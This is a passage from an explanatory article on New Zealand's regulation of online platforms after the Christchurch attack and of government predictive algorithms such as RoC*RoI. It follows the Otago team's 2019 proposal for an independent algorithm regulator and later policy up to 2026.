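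This settles less than she suggested. A later ruling can establish that the video was illegal all along, but on 15 March the providers could only guess what that ruling would be. They also blocked whole sites, and a ruling on one video doesn't cover the other material on those sites. Retroactivity can also be harsh, since the ruling applied to people who had saved the video before it was classified. Officials advised them to destroy it.

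Urgency is a better defence of the providers, because new copies were appearing every second and a block three days later would have done little good. The need for speed supports short emergency measures under rules known in advance, followed quickly by an official decision. Parliament moved in this direction in 2021, when it amended the Classification Act to let the chief censor issue urgent interim rulings.

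### Algorithms and the Christchurch Call

Removing copies did not change the systems that had recommended the video to people. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern told Parliament that platforms were "the publisher. Not just the postman". In May 2019 she and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and online companies. The companies agreed to review algorithms that may drive users towards terrorist and violent extremist content, and to make changes where this happens. Those changes could include redirecting users to "credible, positive alternatives".

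Ardern had also asked companies to be transparent about this work. The text they agreed to protects trade secrets and warns against "unnecessary disclosure", so outsiders might struggle to check whether anything had changed.

Liddicoat took the technical objections to filtering seriously. Small edits can hide a copy from a filter, and filters also catch innocent material. Facebook kept blocking Good Bitches Baking, a charity that gives home baking to people in difficulty, because of its name. Some Muslims had wanted to see the video of the attack to find out whether relatives had survived. A working group of the AI Forum, an industry and research body, asked whether a classifier should allow or block material when its result is uncertain. But the group thought small changes to recommendation algorithms could have large effects. Liddicoat also reported the argument that platforms already use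 algorithms to choose what people see, and so can redesign them.

### Her doubts about the multistakeholder model

Liddicoat thought the multistakeholder model works for the technical layers of the internet, such as domain names. She asked whether it was "really working" for social media, and whether regulation had become "the only realistic option". Daley, her future deputy, had argued for regulation because platforms "are not the internet". Engineers develop internet standards through open cooperation, whereas a platform makes its own rules and, in his view, can't enforce them. Carter pointed out that societies had always regulated the media and the public square.

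This is consistent with her earlier praise for the engineers, because Facebook's users have no process like rough consensus that gives them a say over its recommendation algorithm. But she framed the point as a question and never specified what a regulator of platforms should do.

She was more definite about civil society, arguing that activists should stop rejecting all regulation of content and support action under the law against specific kinds, such as terrorist material. She wanted activists, academics and engineers to have an equal role with government and business in deciding how to respond to AI's effects on human rights. She also called for more public discussion of AI, and for research on which classifiers to use and how to train AI tools on diverse data.

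### What New Zealand has done since

New Zealand still has no general regulator for online platforms. The New Zealand Government's *Interim Regulatory Impact Statement Reducing the risks of online harm to children* acknowledges that the current approach is fragmented and relies on outdated legislation and voluntary action by platforms. In December 2025, a parliamentary inquiry listed a national online safety regulator among 12 ideas worth further consideration, according to RNZ (2025). When the inquiry's final report came out, Anjum Rahman, who had spoken for the Islamic Women's Council after the Christchurch attack and is now InternetNZ's deputy chair, also called for a duty of care that would require companies to assess and reduce the risks of their own products.

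The government started with children and left a broader online safety framework to a second phase. On 24 August 2026 it introduced the Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill, which would ban under-16s from holding accounts on certain social media platforms and require platforms to assess risks to children every year. Simpson Grierson (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $40 million or 10 per cent of global turnover. The plans also include algorithmic transparency requirements, which would go further than the voluntary review in the Christchurch Call. *Tuanz backs online safety plans but warns on age ban* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a technology users' association asked what resources officials would have to enforce them against global companies.

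Parliament dissolved before voting on the Bill. Graham-McLay (2026) reported in *New Zealand's prime minister proposes banning children from using social media* that two of the three governing parties, ACT and New Zealand First, opposed it and that Labour had not decided. The November election left the governing coalition with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand election produces hung parliament, neither bloc wins majority* (2026). National and Labour together hold 76 seats, so the Bill could still pass if Labour supports it.

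## What did she and her Otago colleagues recommend on government algorithms?

Liddicoat and four colleagues at the University of Otago recommended that New Zealand consider an independent regulator for the predictive models its government agencies use. They thought people already had useful legal rights against bad algorithmic decisions, but that few would be able to use them. New Zealand still has no such regulator.

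### The project

The Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand project began in 2017 under Colin Gavaghan from law, James Maclaurin from philosophy and Alistair Knott from computer science. The University of Otago did not mention Liddicoat when it announced the three-year study. The New Zealand Law Foundation, a charitable trust that supports legal research, committed up to $432,217 to it.

Liddicoat joined later as an assistant research fellow, probably by early 2019, since a journal article listed her among the Otago authors that February. She probably left around 2020, when she went to Silver Fern Farms.

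She co-wrote the project's article and report on government algorithms. She also wrote *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Press, February 2021) with six others. It introduces general readers to questions such as bias, transparency, privacy and liability for harm caused by AI. She did not work on the project's second report, about jobs, which the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Now is the time to rethink work in Aotearoa* (2021) credits to Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin. They favoured a shorter working week.

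### What could someone do about a bad decision?

In October 2018 the Department of Internal Affairs and Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, published a review that found 32 algorithms in 14 government agencies. Liddicoat, as first author, and Gavaghan, Knott, Maclaurin and John Zerilli responded with *The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector*, published in the New Zealand Law Journal in February 2019. They welcomed the review but pointed out that it barely mentioned law and proposed no new legal protections.

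No New Zealand statute dealt specifically with algorithmic decisions, so they worked out how older laws would apply. Suppose a woman applies for an emergency benefit payment. A model trained on past applications rates hers as a high fraud risk, partly because of her postcode, and an official turns her down.

She can appeal through the social security system, but first she needs to know what went wrong. Section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982 entitles her to written reasons, including the findings of fact and the information behind them. The High Court held in 2003 that reasons must allow a reviewing body to "understand the process of thought" that led to the conclusion, which a risk score alone would hardly do. Liddicoat and colleagues saw no reason why section 23 should not cover decisions made with an algorithm's help, though no court had considered the question.

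She might also seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official acted lawfully. If the official simply accepted the score, she could argue that he let the model make a decision the law gave to him. Liddicoat and colleagues thought an official who disregarded a favourable score might face a challenge too, so he needs his own reasons whether or not he follows the score.

An algorithm that uses postcodes may discriminate indirectly. The Human Rights Act covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Removing ethnicity from the data doesn't prevent this if postcodes still largely reveal it. The alternative is to keep ethnicity in the data and use it to test the results for unequal treatment. Liddicoat and her colleagues were unsure which approach was better.

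Finally, the Privacy Act rules on accuracy and correction that Liddicoat had discussed in 2015 would apply to the woman's data, and the ministry must have collected it for a clear purpose. For a complaint to succeed, she would usually have to show that a breach of these rules had harmed her. The project's full report, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019), describes a 2010 case about a debt collector that passed data to a credit reporter automatically. The Privacy Commissioner found that this breached the accuracy rule and that someone had to add a note to the record by hand, but the woman who complained in that case could not show that the breach had harmed her.

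The applicant has several remedies if she knows a model scored her and has the time and expertise to pursue them. Even then, her own file won't show whether the model treats everyone from her suburb the same way. Liddicoat and her colleagues said this "wide angle" view was missing. They reported growing support for some kind of oversight agency, but in February they still left open whether New Zealand needed a new regulator.

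### Why predictive models?

Liddicoat and her Otago colleagues had a proposal by May. She is the last of five authors listed on the full report, which concentrates on predictive models. These models use known facts to estimate an unknown outcome, after learning from past cases in which both were known. The outcome can be in the past, such as whether someone has already committed fraud.

Gavaghan and colleagues focused on predictive models because "artificial intelligence" is too vague for a legal rule. A broad definition could cover automatic doors, which sense people, and calculators, which do arithmetic, but hardly anyone wants an AI regulator to inspect those. Predictive models are easier to identify, and anyone with the right data can check their predictions against what happened. The same questions about accuracy, bias and explanation apply whether the model is a simple statistical formula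 or a neural network.

This definition leaves out some risky tools. Since 2007 New Zealand police have scored young offenders using a checklist of factors such as their friends and family. People devised the checklist by hand, so it isn't a predictive model. In 2017 the National Party proposed using its scores to help decide who should go to "boot camps". Critics feared that a disproportionate number of Māori would be sent to the camps, and that young people would suffer for the behaviour of those around them. Gavaghan and colleagues acknowledged the problem and wanted some rules to depend on a tool's use and potential harm instead of its design.

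### RoC*RoI

Their main New Zealand example is RoC*RoI, short for "risk of re-conviction × risk of re-imprisonment". Psychologists at the Department of Justice developed it in the mid-1990s. Judges have seen its scores in pre-sentence reports, and the Parole Board has received them too. The scores help determine which offenders can enter rehabilitation programmes.

RoC*RoI uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Its inputs include:

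- the offender's sex
- any offence before the age of 13
- the number of past sentences and the seriousness of the offences
- time spent out of prison since the age of 13
- the gap between the two most recent sentences
- whether the most serious current offence is a traffic offence

These are mostly facts about the past, so an offender can't lower the score by, for example, finishing a course.

The model originally used ethnicity as well. In 2003 the Department of Corrections found that it could set the effect of ethnicity to zero without losing accuracy, because ethnicity correlated closely with other inputs. If those inputs carry the same information, the change may have had little effect on the scores. Emily Keddell, another Otago academic, argued that the age at first offence and the number of convictions would still over-identify Māori as high risk. Past discrimination in policing would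 make this worse, because it would affect the criminal records that the model uses.

Gavaghan and colleagues gave no accuracy figure for RoC*RoI, although accuracy was the first concern they listed. They explained a common measure, the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Many fields accept 0.7, which means the model ranks about three in ten of these pairs wrongly.

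A model's accuracy doesn't determine whether it is fair, as a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, showed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated 42 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 22 per cent of white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a score meant the same thing for everyone. Among those who scored seven, for instance, 61 per cent of black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

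Both sides had their figures right. Suppose 50 people reoffend in one group of 100, and 20 in another group of 100. A model flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of those who don't reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, eight of them wrongly, which is 10 per cent. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model can't equalise all three of these rates at once. Gavaghan and colleagues therefore told agencies to consider which kind of fairness suits each use. This is good advice, but the choice is partly political, so agencies should make it in public.

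### Does it help to keep a human in the loop?

Much of the reassurance in the government's 2018 review came from keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person makes or reviews any decision informed by a computer system. Gavaghan and colleagues warned that this could become a "regulatory placebo", a measure that makes people feel protected without protecting them.

Their argument comes from research on automation, which shows that people supervising a system stop looking for errors as it becomes more reliable. Experts do this about as much as novices, and training barely helps. Much of the research concerns vehicles, aircraft and ships, so it may not apply fully to office work. But there is some evidence from offices too. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the writer Virginia Eubanks found that child welfare workers were tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match a model's.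 Liddicoat and colleagues cited a tool that Washington DC had used in juvenile cases since 2004. When defence lawyers looked into it in 2018, they found only two studies of whether it worked, one of them an unpublished master's thesis, and neither showed that it did.

New Zealand court cases show that human judgment can both improve risk assessments and introduce errors. In one case, the Court of Appeal gave the example of a released offender who becomes tetraplegic in an accident. He would then pose almost no risk of reoffending, but a score based on his record would not reflect this. In another case, someone had miscalculated a risk score by hand, and the court directed that judges should in future see only electronically calculated results.

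Gavaghan and colleagues therefore wanted human review where it helps. They suggested that officials form their own view before looking at the algorithm's score, though they wanted more research on whether this works. They also thought any right to human review should come with a right to know that a machine was involved.

Liddicoat and her colleagues saw merit in letting software decide simple cases without human supervision. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state accident insurer, uses software that either approves a claim or passes it to staff, and never declines one. This gives people and software separate jobs, so nobody has to monitor the software for rare mistakes.

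### The proposed regulator

The New Zealand Law Foundation's *New Research finds Government AI use needs Guidelines and Regulator* (2019) announced that the report recommended a new, independent regulator. The report is more tentative. It asks the government to "consider" one and offers no detailed design, but it does outline how the process might work:

1. An agency that wants a new model, or a new use for an old one, first assesses the privacy, human rights and ethical risks itself.
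2. It sends the regulator a report with an accuracy rating.
3. The regulator clears the proposal, asks for more information or sets conditions. In rare cases it refuses permission.
4. The agency monitors the model in use and reports back every one or three years.
5. The regulator keeps a register of models and publishes an annual report listing their inputs and outputs, except where people could use this to game the system.

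Gavaghan and colleagues preferred a "hard-edged" body that could demand answers and say no. They doubted that the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, both former employers of Liddicoat's, could share this job. Agencies would have to deal with several offices, and it wasn't clear that any of them had the staff or technical skill to test a model. They would accept an existing organisation in the role if it had enough money. They also thought the regulator would need a member who could speak about Māori experience, because Māori are heavily over-represented in some areas where agencies use these models, such as criminal justice.

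The legal scholar Chris Reed had argued that a regulator for AI would be premature until people understood the risks. Gavaghan and colleagues replied that the risks of predictive models in government were already reasonably clear. This reply is convincing for tools like RoC*RoI, which had been around for two decades.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the report. In the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*, political scientist Amy Fletcher praised its survey of existing regulation and called for better public understanding of algorithms. Benjamin Liu, a commercial law lecturer, stressed the benefits of AI, noting that police in New Delhi had used facial recognition to recover 3,000 missing children in four days.

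Computer scientist David Parry was more critical. He thought the report understated the risks and that nobody could judge these systems just by checking them against a set of rules. He wanted a regulator, like a medicines agency, that would require independent studies showing that an algorithm works and could stop its use if results were poor. Gavaghan and colleagues had discussed the medicines model and also wanted monitoring after launch. But their process begins with a government agency assessing its own tool, and Parry was right that this is weaker evidence than an independent trial.

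### What the government did instead

In 2020 the government introduced the Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments that agencies can choose to sign. Signatories promise, among other things, to explain their decisions, keep human oversight and have others review their algorithms. James Shaw, the minister responsible, called the charter a world first.

Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026), in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, traced what happened to it. An independent review after the first year suggested an annually updated register and asked the government to consider an oversight body. They found no public sign that the government had considered such a body. Officials have promised a central AI register, but only by 2027. An expert panel now advises on AI but has no oversight powers. In December 2023 the government added a toolkit for assessing an algorithm's impact, but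 no agency has published a completed assessment.

Policy has since moved towards encouraging AI. A public service AI framework came out in January 2025, and the government released a national AI strategy that July. The strategy mainly aimed to help businesses adopt AI, and it relied on existing law. Parliament has allowed automated decisions in some statutes, typically on the condition that the system is reasonably reliable and that a person can act in its place. This approach resembles that of a 2018 bill on court fines, which the Otago team considered a useful model.

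### Is existing law enough?

Knott, who helped write the 2019 report, also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Bocacao and others. They argue that New Zealand already has the right basic laws for government AI, and that the problem is overlapping guidance that is hard to navigate. They want a single New Zealand Artificial Intelligence Manual, modelled on the government's information security manual, that sets out which technical safeguards agencies should use. Their argument doesn't cover private-sector AI, and they accept that the wider harms of AI call for more regulation.

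Bocacao and colleagues rely heavily on section 23, the right to reasons, and interpret it strictly. In 2019 Gavaghan and colleagues had hoped that a simpler model could explain a complex one's decisions by imitating it, but Bocacao and colleagues consider an approximate or after-the-fact explanation insufficient. On their reading, an agency may not let a model that it can't faithfully explain make the final decision on someone's benefit.

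That would strongly protect the woman in the invented case, but she would still have to find out about the model and ask for reasons. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could help her afterwards. Bocacao and colleagues also propose a public register and expert reviews, which would make problems easier to find. But they expect agencies to take part largely out of concern for their reputations, and this concern has not yet led any agency to publish an impact assessment.

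In *Moving in parallel* (September 2026), Lala, Erwin and Gluckman called for an independent oversight body with a legal mandate. They argued that agencies can't keep the public's trust if they design, assess and audit their own systems. The body would work alongside the Privacy Commissioner and Ombudsman, reviewing high-impact uses, checking impact assessments and keeping a public register.

This is close to what the Otago team proposed in 2019, and the record of the Charter supports it. It also fits with the manual, since an independent reviewer would need standards to check agencies against. But Lala and colleagues would give their body less power than the Otago team proposed for its regulator. Their body could recommend that an agency correct, pause or stop a harmful system, but they don't propose letting it refuse permission before the agency starts.
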